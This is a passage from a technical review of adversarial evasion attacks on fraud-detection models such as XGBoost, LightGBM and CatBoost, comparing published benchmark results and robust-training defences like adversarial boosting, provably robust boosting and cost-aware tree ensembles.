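| Data | Random ranking | Square Attack, A | Square Attack, B | Altered records that are valid | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.002 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 100% | 0.002 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.548 | 3.2% | 0.060 |
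| Sparkov | 0.006 | 0.109 | 0.678 | 19.5% | – |
| Lending Club | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.360 | 24.3% | 0.185 |

Under the unconstrained Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, XGBoost ranked payments almost at random. Filtering removed about 97 percent of the altered records and brought PR-AUC back to 0.548. On the three datasets with validity rules, the neural network's scores under Square Attack after filtering were within 0.003 of its scores without an attack. XGBoost therefore probably scores close to 0.548 on unaltered payments.

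This affects one of the benchmark's main conclusions. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network has the highest PR-AUC of the three models under A and the lowest under B, while XGBoost goes from last to first. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the protocol can change which model looks most robust. But if filtering mostly restores the original payments, the B ranking largely reflects how accurate the models are without an attack. XGBoost was probably the most accurate model on ordinary payments and the worst affected by unrestricted changes.

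The number of changed predictions is also a poor way to compare models, because a model that flags few cases to begin with has few flags for an attack to remove. On the loan data, Square Attack changed 2,797.3 of the neural network's predictions but only 290.3 of XGBoost's. The smaller number doesn't show that XGBoost is the better model, since its PR-AUC of 0.179 is slightly below that of a random ranking.

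A bank would most want to know how well XGBoost resists an attacker who makes only valid changes to editable features. FraudBench does not report this, because Zeng and colleagues ran C1 and C2 only with CAPGD. Square Attack could follow the same rules by repairing each random change before scoring it.

On IEEE-CIS, the missing PR-AUC should lie between 0.037 and 0.548. The neural network's results don't narrow this range much. On IEEE-CIS, its score under C2 was close to its score without an attack, but on the loan data it was as low as under the unconstrained attack. The IEEE-CIS result is more relevant, and it is encouraging for the bank, but XGBoost may rely more than the neural network on the columns that a fraudster can edit.

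### Why 0.774 and 0.002 can't be compared

On the Kaggle card data, XGBoost has a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. The two attacks may have had very different limits on how much they could change a record, so these scores alone don't show that HopSkipJump is far more dangerous. Square Attack could change each column by at most 0.1. Zeng and colleagues state no limit for HopSkipJump, and the algorithm doesn't need one, because it starts from a record that the model already misclassifies. Without a limit, nearly every attempt can count as a success, even if the remaining change is huge.

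HopSkipJump's other results fit this explanation. It brought XGBoost's PR-AUC close to that of a random ranking on all three datasets, roughly as one would expect if every altered record ended up just past the threshold, where fraudulent and genuine payments have similar scores. A fair comparison would report the size of each change and count only changes of at most 0.1.

The Kaggle results also depend on very few frauds. To save computing time, Zeng and colleagues kept a random tenth of each dataset, with the same share of frauds, and used a fifth of that for testing. This left about 49 of the 492 frauds in the sample and about ten in the test set, so missing one more fraud lowers recall by about ten percentage points. Square Attack changed two of XGBoost's predictions across all three runs, an average of 0.7 per run.

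XGBoost's PR-AUC had a standard deviation of 0.223 across the three runs. That is much larger than the gap between its score and the ensemble's 0.728 or the neural network's 0.651, so the Kaggle results can't show which of the three models is most robust to Square Attack. Scores on the other test sets depend less on a few cases, because there are about 410 frauds in IEEE-CIS, 156 in Sparkov and 5,400 defaults in the loan data.

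### The published results side by side

Only Melo and colleagues measured how often feasible attacks evade a boosted tree model on real card payments. They found success rates of 20 to 80 percent, depending on the attack budget, but they used one company's data and one set of assumed costs.

FraudBench tests XGBoost on card data but reports no success rate for it, and Kireev and colleagues average their results for boosted trees with those for two other kinds of model. Every other rate in the table comes from a model other than boosted trees, from data other than card data or, in the production test, from a system that the researchers don't describe.

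The two highest rates come from tests that favoured the attacker. In the loan test the attacker could edit most of the fields, and in *Foe for Fraud* the attacker submitted only frauds that had already evaded another model. The two lowest, 13.6 and 28 percent, come from a production system and from a test in which the attacker couldn't see or set any aggregated feature. Because the conditions differ so much, averaging these rates or ranking the models by them would be meaningless.

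The first three rows, marked "Yes" or "Partly" in the last column, concern boosted trees on card fraud.

| Study | Target model | Data | What the attacker has | Feasibility enforced? | Inputs counted | Result | Boosted trees on card fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues, random search | LightGBM | Real online card payments | Decisions | Yes, including effects on aggregates | Attacked frauds, each with up to 500 tries | About 20–80%, depending on budget | **Yes** |
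| Zeng and colleagues, Square Attack | XGBoost | IEEE-CIS | Scores | No under A, filtered afterwards under B | All test records | PR-AUC 0.037 under A, 0.548 under B | **Yes** |
| Kireev and colleagues | Average of boosted trees, logistic regression and TabNet | IEEE-CIS | Scores | Three editable features, treated as independent | Transactions originally classified correctly | 45.3% for $10, 56.6% for $30 | **Partly** |
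| *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, main test | XGBoost | German Credit loans | Scores or decisions | Data types and editable fields | 82 flagged bad risks | 100%, or 0% with the wrong threshold | No |
| *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, production test | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | A surrogate | Data types and editable fields | 44 submitted frauds | 13.6% | Unknown |
| Carminati and colleagues, black-box | XGBoost | Bank transfers with invented frauds | Older data from the same bank and a month of the victim's history | Yes, including effects on aggregates | Transfers that the surrogate accepted, averaged by victim | 80–87% | No |
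| Rajhans and Khawarev | XGBoost | Phishing web addresses | Scores | No | 300 test records | Average accuracy 0.362 under Square Attack, 0.980 under ZOO | No |
| *Foe for Fraud* | Random forest | Kaggle card data | The training data | No | 36 frauds that had fooled a logistic regression | 94% | No |
| Lunghi and colleagues, FRAUD-RLA | Random forest | Simulated card payments, half of them frauds | Decisions | Only transaction features editable, extreme values rejected | All of the first 4,000 attempts | 28% | No |

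## Training trees to resist evasion

The detectors in these tests mostly learned from ordinary transactions, so their training took no account of which fields a fraudster can edit. Adversarial training tries to correct this by fitting the model to altered inputs as well. In its usual form, it looks for the model that solves:

minimise the sum of max loss(model(z), y)

The sum runs over the training transactions, y is the correct label, and z is any altered version of the transaction that the attacker could submit. Training minimizes the total loss, assuming the attacker submits the version of each transaction with the highest loss.

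Boosted trees can't be trained to resist evasion the way neural networks can, by following the gradient to a damaging altered input and then adjusting all the weights. A boosted model's score is flat between splits, so there is no gradient to follow. Exact search is slow. Zhang and colleagues measured 375 seconds per image on a model that classifies handwritten digits, and at that speed a million altered images would take about 12 years. Boosting also fits one tree at a time and never revises the earlier ones. If the first tree relies on a split that is easy to cross, later trees can offset its effect but can't remove it.

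The methods below date from 2016 to 2019, and none of the papers that introduced them used card fraud data. Melo and colleagues later trained a model on altered card payments using their own method.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues added altered images to the training data of their model of handwritten 2s and 6s, using their fast search that changes one feature at a time. Each round of boosting had three steps:

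1. For each of the 11,876 training images, change up to 28 of its 784 pixels so that the current model is as wrong as possible.
2. Add the altered images, with their correct labels, to the originals.
3. Fit the next tree to the combined set, then discard the altered images.

The hardened model needed deeper trees, with six levels of splits instead of four, but its test error was slightly lower, at 0.20 percent compared with 0.25 percent for the ordinary model. It was also the hardest of all the tested models to evade, measured by the number of pixels an attacker had to change. By the three other distance measures, it was easier to evade than the ordinary model.

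The size of the gain is uncertain. The exact solver hadn't finished on the hardened model after a day, so the researchers limited it to an hour and reported the smallest change it had found. The true minimum could be smaller. The losses on the other distances are more certain, because the hardened model's scores there were below the ordinary model's even though they may be too high.

This training prepares a model for, roughly, a fraudster who can completely rewrite a few fields. One who makes small changes to many fields might find the hardened model easier to evade than the ordinary one.

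Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that the benefit was so narrow because the altered images appear late in training, so only the later trees learn from them. The first few trees, which are not robust, stay in the model and may be its weak point.

### Choosing each split by its worst case

Hongge Chen and colleagues trained every tree to resist evasion, starting with the first round. They changed how XGBoost chooses splits by scoring each possible split as if an attacker had already moved the training examples that lie near it.

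As an invented example, suppose that ten payments reach a node. The genuine ones are for 10, 20, 30, 90 and 95 euros, and the frauds are for 105, 130, 155, 400 and 500 euros. If the current model gives each payment a fraud probability of 0.5, and there are no penalties, each side of a split contributes:

(frauds − genuine payments)² / number of payments

XGBoost's gain is half the sum of the two sides' scores, minus a term for the unsplit node that is zero here. A split at 100 euros separates the two classes perfectly and has a gain of ½(25/5 + 25/5) = 5, the highest possible.

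If an attacker can change every amount by up to 25 euros, the payments of 90, 95 and 105 euros can cross the split. If all three do, the left side has three genuine payments and one fraud, and the right side has two genuine payments and four frauds. The gain falls to ½(4/4 + 4/6) = 0.83.

A split at 60 euros has a gain of only 2.14 because it puts the genuine payments of 90 and 95 euros on the same side as the frauds. But an attacker cannot move any payment across it, so the gain stays at 2.14. Robust training chooses this split, while ordinary training chooses the one at 100 euros.

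Finding the worst case gets harder as more payments lie near the split. With 20 of them, there are more than a million ways to assign them to the two sides. The method checks only four, so it can miss the worst case: all the payments stay where they are, all move left, all move right, or each switches sides. At a split of 92.50 euros, the same three payments can cross and the worst gain is again 0.83, but the lowest gain among the four cases is 1.80.

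Hongge Chen and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets, and evading the robust boosted model took a larger average change on every one. The cost in accuracy varied a great deal. These distances use features scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Data | Average change needed, ordinary model | Average change needed, robust model | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
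| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Breast cancer | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| RNA sequences | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| HIGGS particle physics | 0.014 | 0.022 | 76.0% | 70.9% |

Exact search found the distances in the first three rows but ran out of time on HIGGS, so the HIGGS distances come from a black-box attack and may be too high. The two larger tabular datasets, which are probably the better guide to fraud, had smaller gains in robustness and larger losses in accuracy.

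### Lowering a guaranteed bound

Checking four cases gives no guarantee, since the attacker may find a fifth. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train on the simplest of the lower bounds used in verification. For a fraud's log-odds, it is:

bound = base value + sum of the lowest leaf value within reach in each tree

Suppose a fraudster attacks the invented three-tree model with a 230-euro payment in a new country, 50 minutes after the card's last payment. The fraudster can lower the amount by up to 50 euros and wait up to five more minutes. The fraudster can reach both leaves of the amount tree, so its lowest value is −0.4. The time since the last payment stays below an hour and the country doesn't change, so the other trees still contribute +0.9 and +0.8. The lower bound is −2.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.8 = −0.7, which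 gives a score of 0.33. That is above the threshold of 0.2, so no attack within these limits can get the payment accepted.

The bound is easy to compute because it treats each tree separately. A tree with four levels of splits has at most 16 leaves, so a model of 500 such trees needs at most 8,000 checks. The bound can be too pessimistic because it doesn't account for which leaves a payment can reach together.

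The bound also suits a model that grows one tree at a time. For each new tree, the existing trees' part of the bound is already fixed for every training example, and the new tree only adds its own worst leaf. For each possible split, the program looks for the two leaf values that minimise the loss at the bound. This problem is convex, so a simple search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The program then prunes the tree as needed, so that every new tree lowers the bound on the total training loss.

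For stumps, which are trees with a single split, Andriushchenko and Hein compute the worst case exactly by grouping the stumps by feature and finding the attacker's best value for each feature separately. The three-tree model consists of stumps, and 0.33 is the lowest score this attacker can reach.

The table gives the percentage of test examples that models with four-level trees got wrong, first without an attack and then under the worst attack within the limit.

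| Data | Limit per feature | Ordinary boosting | Robust splitting | Provably robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7, 81.0 | 0.7, 13.1 | 0.7, 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7, 55.2 | 22.1, 40.3 | 27.3, 35.7 |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 3.4, 37.6 | 10.2, 24.2 | 6.9, 21.3 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 0.4, 89.6 | 0.5, 6.9 | 0.7, 3.8 |

Provably robust boosting had the lowest error under attack on all eight datasets in this comparison, beating a form of adversarial training on altered examples each time. The quickly computed upper bound on that error was never more than half a percentage point above the exact value. Robust training can also raise the error without an attack, which rose from 22.7 to 27.3 percent on the diabetes dataset.

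Training time is also a serious obstacle for a bank with about as many payments as the 34 million in Melo and colleagues' data, because in the worst case the time grows with the square of the number of training examples.

### Attackers as costed rules

In these experiments, robust splitting and provably robust boosting assume the attacker can move every feature equally far in both directions. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) instead describes the attacker with rewriting rules. Each rule specifies which feature can change, from what values, by how much and at what cost, and the attacker can apply rules until the budget runs out. For example, a hypothetical rule for card payments might let the attacker lower an amount between 100 and 1,000 euros by up to 50 euros at a cost of 5, so an attacker with a budget of 10 could apply it twice.

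Treant sorts the training examples at each possible split into those that stay on the left whatever the attacker does, those that stay on the right, and those that the attacker can send either way. For the last group, it counts whichever side gives the larger loss:

loss under attack = loss on the left + loss on the right + sum of max(loss if left, loss if right)

The loss under attack is convex if the usual loss is convex. A numerical solver can therefore find the best leaf values and the attacker's best response together, without listing every assignment of transactions to leaves.

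A split that looks safe can become unsafe as the tree grows. In the Treant paper's example of seven records, robust leaf values reduce the loss under attack from 5 to 3.7. Splitting the right-hand leaf again then raises the loss to 3.75, because the attacker now does better by leaving one record on the left. Treant restricts the new leaf values so that the attacker gains nothing by switching, and the loss falls to 3.

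Calzavara and colleagues used Treant to train random forests, not boosted trees, on census, wine and credit card default data. The default data record whether 30,000 customers failed to pay their bills and contain no fraud labels. At the largest attack budget, Treant had an AUC of 0.744 on the default data, compared with 0.622 for adversarial boosting and 0.613 for robust splitting. They report a slight loss of performance without an attack.

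Robust splitting did worse than adversarial boosting in most of these tests, which seems to conflict with the results of Hongge Chen and colleagues. But the attackers in the two sets of tests were very different. A model that resists small shifts in every feature may do badly against an attacker who can make large changes to three features.

Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019), in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, applied costed rules to boosted trees in LightGBM. A tree can only split between values that occur in the training data, so the possible boxes are known before training starts, and one altered record from each is enough. The method also replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

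log(e^a + e^b + …)

The function log(eᵃ + eᵇ + …) approximates the maximum of a, b and so on, which are the losses on the altered versions of one record. With losses of 2.0 and 0.1, the result is 2.14, close to the maximum of 2.0. Unlike the maximum, this function has a gradient everywhere, so ordinary gradient boosting can minimise it.

The only test used census data and modeled an attacker who pretends to earn more than $50,000 to qualify for a loan.

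| Training | F1 without attack | F1 under attack | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 0.693 | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| Adversarial boosting | 0.631 | 0.626 | 0.505 |
| Costed rules | 0.710 | 0.658 | 0.663 |

The new method scored 0.028 higher than ordinary boosting under attack, but it also scored 0.017 higher without an attack, so only part of the gain came from better resistance. Adversarial boosting lost recall because all the altered records it added described low earners, which made the model predict low incomes too often. On card data, the altered records would all be frauds, so the same imbalance would probably produce more false alarms.

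### Costs that differ by feature and direction

Rules can express very detailed costs, but working through their combinations during training is expensive. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, simplify the problem by giving each feature two limits, one for how far the attacker can lower it and one for how far they can raise it:

allowed range = [x − l, x + h]

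An expert ranks the cost to an attacker of changing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The paper suggests considering the money involved, whether the change would defeat the purpose of the attack, and whether it would attract suspicion. Lower-cost changes get wider limits. One set of limits in the experiments was 12, 6, 3 and 0 percent of the feature's maximum value, in order from negligible to high cost.

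An invented ranking for card fraud shows why direction matters:

| Feature | Cost of lowering it | Cost of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Medium, because the fraudster gets less | Negligible |
| Card's payments in the past 24 hours | Low, because the fraudster can wait | Medium, because each extra payment risks a decline |
| Card's average weekly spend | High, because it takes weeks | Medium, because it takes large purchases |

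If the largest amount in the data were 5,000 euros, these limits would let the attacker lower a payment by 150 euros or raise it by 600.

The limits can also depend on the example. Genuine customers don't alter their payments to get them declined, so a bank could set their limits to zero. In the earlier example of ten payments, this reverses the choice of split:

| Split | Gain without attack | Worst gain if every payment can move 25 euros either way | Worst gain if only frauds can move, and only down |
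|---|---|---|---|
| 60 euros | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 100 euros | 5.00 | 0.83 | 3.33 |

If the attacker can alter only fraudulent payments, they can hide the fraud of 105 euros but can't move the genuine payments of 90 and 95 euros above the split. Robust training then splits at 100 euros, as ordinary training does, and no longer groups the two genuine payments with the frauds. Training against changes that nobody would make can therefore cause false alarms for no benefit.

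Yizheng Chen and colleagues also replaced the four-case check. Their algorithm takes the examples that could cross the split one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. For the split at 92.50 euros, it finds the true worst gain of 0.83. Across four benchmark datasets, it found a worse case than the older check at 88 to almost 100 percent of splits. With equal limits for all features, evading the resulting boosted models took changes 2.78 times as large as for ordinary models, and 1.25 times as large as for models trained with the 2019 robust-splitting method. Chen and colleagues reported no comparison with provably robust boosting.

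The main test of unequal costs used a detector of spam links on Twitter, with 25 features and about 423,000 labelled tweets. Spammers can easily use fewer hashtags, for example, but posting many more tweets makes an account look suspicious, and changing the geographical spread of their servers is harder still. The researchers trained 19 cost-aware models with different limits and attacked them with an exact search that minimised a weighted cost. Each unit of change counted as 1 in a negligible-cost feature, 2 in a low-cost feature and 4 in a medium-cost feature. The search ruled out changes to high-cost features.

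| Training | Average attack cost | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.010 | 99.38% | 0.89% | 99.7% |
| Robust splitting, equal limits of 0.03 | 0.080 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 81.8% |
| Robust splitting, equal limits of 0.05 | 0.133 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 79.1% |
| Cost-aware, narrow limits | 0.099 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 96.1% |
| Cost-aware, wider limits | 0.106 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 79.5% |
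| Cost-aware, widest limits | 0.034 | 93.85% | 9.62% | 69.1% |

The paper's headline result is a cost-aware model with an attack cost of 0.106, which is 10.6 times the ordinary model's. A bank would probably prefer the cost-aware model with narrow limits. Its attack cost was 9.9 times the ordinary model's, and at a false positive rate of 1 percent it still caught 96.1 percent of spam, compared with 79.5 percent for the headline model. Robust splitting with equal limits of 0.05 had a higher attack cost than the headline model and almost the same recall. The main evidence for unequal costs is therefore the model with narrow limits, because no model with equal limits came close to matching both its attack cost and its recall.

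Wider limits don't reliably make a model more robust. The widest limits in the table produced the least accurate model, which was only 3.4 times as costly to attack as the ordinary one. A bank would have to try several settings and measure the accuracy and attack cost of each.

Factors other than the cost model may explain some of the gain. The robust models had 150 trees with up to 24 levels of splits, while the ordinary one had 30 trees with up to eight. The robust models also flagged more legitimate links, and a stricter model is harder to evade. The attack used the same cost ranking as the training, so if the experts overestimated the cost of changing a feature, the true attack cost would be lower than the measured one.

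Fraud data would be a harder test because frauds are often well under 1 percent of card payments, whereas about 44 percent of the tweets were spam. On a benchmark where about a tenth of the examples were positive, a random forest trained with the new algorithm and equal limits rarely predicted the positive class. It was 92 percent accurate but had an AUC of only 0.75. A fraud detector that failed in this way would miss most frauds even if the fraudsters didn't try to evade it.

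The limits also apply to each feature separately, so they allow an attacker to lower a payment's amount without changing the card's 24-hour total. A bank could set limits on aggregated features wide enough to cover the changes that altered payments would cause in them, but the model would then also have to resist many impossible combinations of values.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate for a fraudulent transaction proves that no change within stated limits would let it evade a particular model at a particular threshold. It covers every attack algorithm that stays within those limits, including ones not yet invented, but it no longer applies if the bank retrains the model or raises the threshold.

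Separate limits on each feature can't exactly represent a fraudster's total budget. Suppose a fraudster is willing to give up 30 euros, and that each euro cut from the transaction amount costs one euro, while each hour of waiting costs 10. To cover everything the fraudster can afford, the certificate has to allow a reduction of 30 euros and a wait of three hours. These limits also allow both changes at once, which would cost 60 euros, so some frauds will fail the test even though this fraudster could never disguise them. Limits of 20 euros and two hours would certify more frauds, but the guarantee wouldn't hold against someone who spent all 30 euros on lowering the amount.

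A new card is a bigger problem because, for a single price, it can change every aggregated feature of the card at once, possibly by a large amount. If the limits were wide enough to include such changes, the bank could certify few frauds. Narrower limits would leave out the card changes that were especially effective in Melo and colleagues' attacks. Even if a bank could certify 95 of every 100 frauds, a fraudster with many cards could keep trying until one of the other five got through.

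The certificate also applies to the original fraud, but the bank sees only the altered payment and can't tell what the fraudster started from. The bank can use certificates to estimate how many past frauds its model would still catch if they were slightly altered, but not to prove that an incoming payment is genuine.

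## Defences tested on fraud detectors

Two studies have trained boosted trees on fraud data to resist evasion and then attacked the trained models. Melo and colleagues trained LightGBM on altered card payments, and a group at the Swiss university EPFL changed the inputs that LightGBM and CatBoost (another gradient-boosting implementation) learn from. Most other defences have been tested only on neural networks or on data unrelated to fraud, and some are supported only by argument.

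### Training on altered card payments

Melo and colleagues used the first 10 weeks of their card data for training, the next 4 for validation and the last 6 for testing, so the test payments were all later than the ones the model had learned from. They started with an ordinary LightGBM model, built on about 250 engineered features, and repeated four steps:

1. Take a share of the frauds in the training data and search for the changes that lower each one's score the most within the attack budget.
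2. Carry the changes through to the aggregated features, and put the altered frauds in place of the originals.
3. Add trees to the model until its performance on the validation data stops improving.
4. Attack all the validation frauds again, using the updated model. Stop if performance under attack has levelled off, and otherwise go back to step 1.

The attacks have to be repeated because new trees add splits, and a change that evaded the old model may not evade the new one. But the loop keeps all of the ordinary model's trees. Critics of adversarial boosting had blamed its limited benefit on its early, non-robust trees, and this loop starts with a whole model of them.

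On the validation data, attacking a larger share of the frauds made the model robust sooner, but robustness ended up at similar levels for all the shares. Larger shares also harmed performance on unaltered payments more. Melo and colleagues chose 5 percent.

On the test data, moderate attacks cut the ordinary model's partial AUC by about 30 percent, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage. Without an attack, the adversarially trained models did 4 to 7 percent worse than the ordinary one, and those trained on the strongest attacks did worst. At the same false positive rate, they would miss more frauds than the ordinary model. To catch those frauds, a bank would have to lower its threshold and flag more genuine payments.

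Whether robust training is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters adapt. If it lowers performance by 4 to 7 percent on every fraud and completely prevents a 30 percent drop on altered ones, it becomes worthwhile once fraudsters alter 13 to 23 percent of frauds in this way. The real threshold is probably higher, because a robust model still loses some performance under attack.

Training against the largest budget wasn't always best. A budget of 65 gave about the same robustness as 82, the maximum cost of an attack without time changes, partly because both allow the same kinds of change. A model trained with a budget of 30, which rules out new cards, resisted attacks with small budgets better than models trained with larger budgets. One likely reason is that a search with a larger budget often picks a new card, so the model trains on fewer frauds in which only the amount or location has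 changed.

The test attacks were new, but they used the same kinds of change and the same costs as the training attacks. A fraudster with a different method might do better. Rajhans and Khawarev found a small example of this when they retrained XGBoost on phishing data. They added records altered by Square Attack, equal in number to a quarter of the training set. Accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.001, and average accuracy under Square Attack rose from about 0.36 to roughly 0.755. Under ZOO, however, average accuracy fell from 0.977 to 0.928.

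Adversarial training can also lose its benefit if the defender misjudges the attacker's budget or aims. In their 2022 paper on attack costs, Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained neural networks and found that an attacker with far more money than the defender had assumed still made a high profit. On home-loan data, one model trained with the same budget for every application let a profit-seeking attacker gain more than an undefended model did. Training with a budget that grew with the application's value worked better. Melo and colleagues used one budget for all frauds, whatever the amount.

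### Merging values that are cheap to swap

Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, took a different route. They adversarially trained a neural network and passed part of what it had learned to the trees:

1. Sort each numerical feature into ten bins, so that every feature is a category. Train a neural network whose first layer turns each category into a list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, a simulated attacker with a fixed budget in dollars swaps categories, and the embeddings adjust to limit the damage.
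2. Merge embeddings that lie close together by replacing them with their average.
3. Train the boosted trees on the merged embeddings with standard software.

Trees need the merging step because they can split between any two different numbers, however close. If two free email providers end up with similar embeddings, merging those embeddings prevents any split from separating the providers, so a fraudster gains nothing by swapping one for the other.

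The researchers tested the method on IEEE-CIS, on applications for bank accounts, and on simulated card payments. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data and attack budget | Model | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Robust embeddings, no attack | Robust embeddings, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2 | 53.9 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | CatBoost | 76.5 | 51.1 | 76.1 | 72.0 |
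| Account applications, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1 | 49.2 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| Account applications, $1 | CatBoost | 74.4 | 48.2 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Simulated cards, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1 | 69.9 | 79.6 | 72.5 |
| Simulated cards, $100 | CatBoost | 83.3 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 71.9 |

Half the records in each dataset were frauds, and the attacker altered only those. The ordinary LightGBM model's drop of 27.3 points on IEEE-CIS therefore means the attack hid about 55 percent of all frauds. With robust embeddings, it hid less than 2 percent. The method was hardly worth using on the simulated card payments, where CatBoost gained 0.2 points under attack and lost 3.6 points without one.

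The IEEE-CIS result is less impressive than it looks. As in the 2022 paper, $10 didn't cover a new card, so the attacker could change only the email domain and the device type. Leaving both features out of the model would stop this attacker completely, so a bank should compare the method with that much simpler defence.

The balanced data also obscure how false positives would affect genuine customers. If LightGBM's errors on IEEE-CIS were split evenly between the two classes, it would flag about a fifth of genuine payments. The results don't show how many more frauds it would miss at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

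The same experiments include a rare test of robust tree algorithms on fraud data, and those algorithms did badly. A 2020 extension of provably robust boosting, applied to single-split trees on IEEE-CIS, had an accuracy of 52.4 percent without an attack and 11.1 percent with one. Ordinary boosting with single-split trees scored 66.9 and 44.7 percent. Robust splitting protected a random forest, which scored 69.0 percent with or without an attack, but the ordinary forest scored 83.6 percent without one. Both robust methods treat all features alike, which makes little sense for categorical features.

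The amount of merging strongly affects accuracy under attack. On the account applications, boosted single-split trees scored 51.9 percent with a merging threshold of 0.05, 70.9 percent with 0.15 and 67.7 percent with 0.2. Too little merging leaves the attacker with useful swaps, while too much removes information useful for classification.

### FraudBench's comparison of defences

Zeng and colleagues tested adversarial training and clipping on their neural network. They did not adversarially train XGBoost, but they also report results for their ensemble, which includes XGBoost. The scores below are PR-AUCs. The attack was unrestricted on the Kaggle data, but on the other three datasets it could change only editable features and had to keep records valid.

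| Data | Neural network, no attack | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, clipping | Attacked, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on the three datasets with validity rules. The improvement was very large on the loan dataset, but only slightly larger than the variation between runs on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. On IEEE-CIS and the loan dataset, the adversarially trained network scored higher under attack than the undefended network did when it was not attacked. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better model of ordinary records rather than resistance to attacks.

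Clipping replaces any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. This attack moved each column by at most 0.1 standard deviations, which left nearly all values inside the limits, so clipping was poorly suited to stopping it. Clipping can also remove useful information. If payments average 70 euros with a standard deviation of 150, it changes a fraudulent payment of 2,000 euros to 520. That may be why the score on Sparkov fell from 0.501 to 0.326. In boosted trees, clipping would change a score only if some tree had a split beyond the limit.

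The ensemble had the best score on the Kaggle data, but each test set had only about ten frauds, so this means little. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it did far worse than the neural network alone. It is unclear whether this is evidence against ensembles, because Zeng and colleagues don't explain how CAPGD attacked an average that includes XGBoost. CAPGD follows the model's gradient, and XGBoost doesn't have one. They treat CAPGD's results on XGBoost alone as if no attack had taken place. Against the ensemble, CAPGD may have followed the gradients of the other two models.

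Even then, the IEEE-CIS result would look odd. The attack barely affected the neural network, which supplies a third of the ensemble's score, yet it pushed the ensemble to 0.030, below the 0.035 of a random ranking. Square Attack, which could change every column, left the ensemble at 0.063. Either the ensemble faced an attack with fewer restrictions, or its logistic regression or XGBoost model was extremely sensitive to the few editable columns.

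### Turning the features upside down

*Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Lindqvist, 2023) proposes a defence that needs no adversarial examples. It scales every feature to between 0 and 1 and trains XGBoost on two copies of the data, the original and an inverted one in which each value a becomes 1 − a. It then inverts each new record before classifying it.

Inverted records mostly land in a different part of the model, whose splits don't exactly mirror those for the originals. For example, an attack might lower a value to 0.199, just past a split at 0.20. The inverted value is 0.801, so the attack fails if the matching split is at 0.81 instead of 0.80.

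Lindqvist tested this on nine datasets, including medical records, handwritten digits, web spam and particle physics, but none about fraud. HopSkipJump fooled the ordinary and robust models on every record they had originally classified correctly. With the defence, between 30 and 95 percent of such records stayed correct on the datasets with full results. The 95 percent figure comes from HIGGS, where the defended model was right on only 43 percent of records without any attack, which is worse than random guessing.

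These attackers didn't know about the inversion and ran their attacks on the model without it. A fraudster who queried a live system would see decisions made after the inversion, so a decision-based attack would adapt to it automatically. The defence therefore makes most sense against someone who has copied the model but not the inversion step.

Lindqvist tested an attacker who knows about the defence, but only on pictures of clothing. In that test, the system classifies four versions of each image (original, inverted, mirrored, and both inverted and mirrored) and accepts a label if at least two versions agree on it. It classified at least 76 percent of the attacked images correctly. However, the attackers seem to have targeted the classifier on one version of the image at a time, and attacking the final vote would be a harder test.

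The same voting scheme can't work on card data because a payment has no mirror image. Lindqvist names this lack of a second symmetry as the method's main limitation. There is therefore no evidence that the method protects a fraud detector against an informed attacker.

### Learning from how fraudsters react

In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) trained detectors, including XGBoost, on generated frauds that imitate the behaviour of real fraudsters at Ant International. Most attack algorithms instead search for any change that lowers the fraud score.

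Their system learns from sequences of fraudulent payments and the responses to them. At each step, a simulated fraudster chooses a card, a device, an amount and a waiting time, and a model adapted from the company's risk system returns an outcome such as success or rejection. The simulated fraudster earns a reward for behaving like real fraudsters, which could include switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejection.

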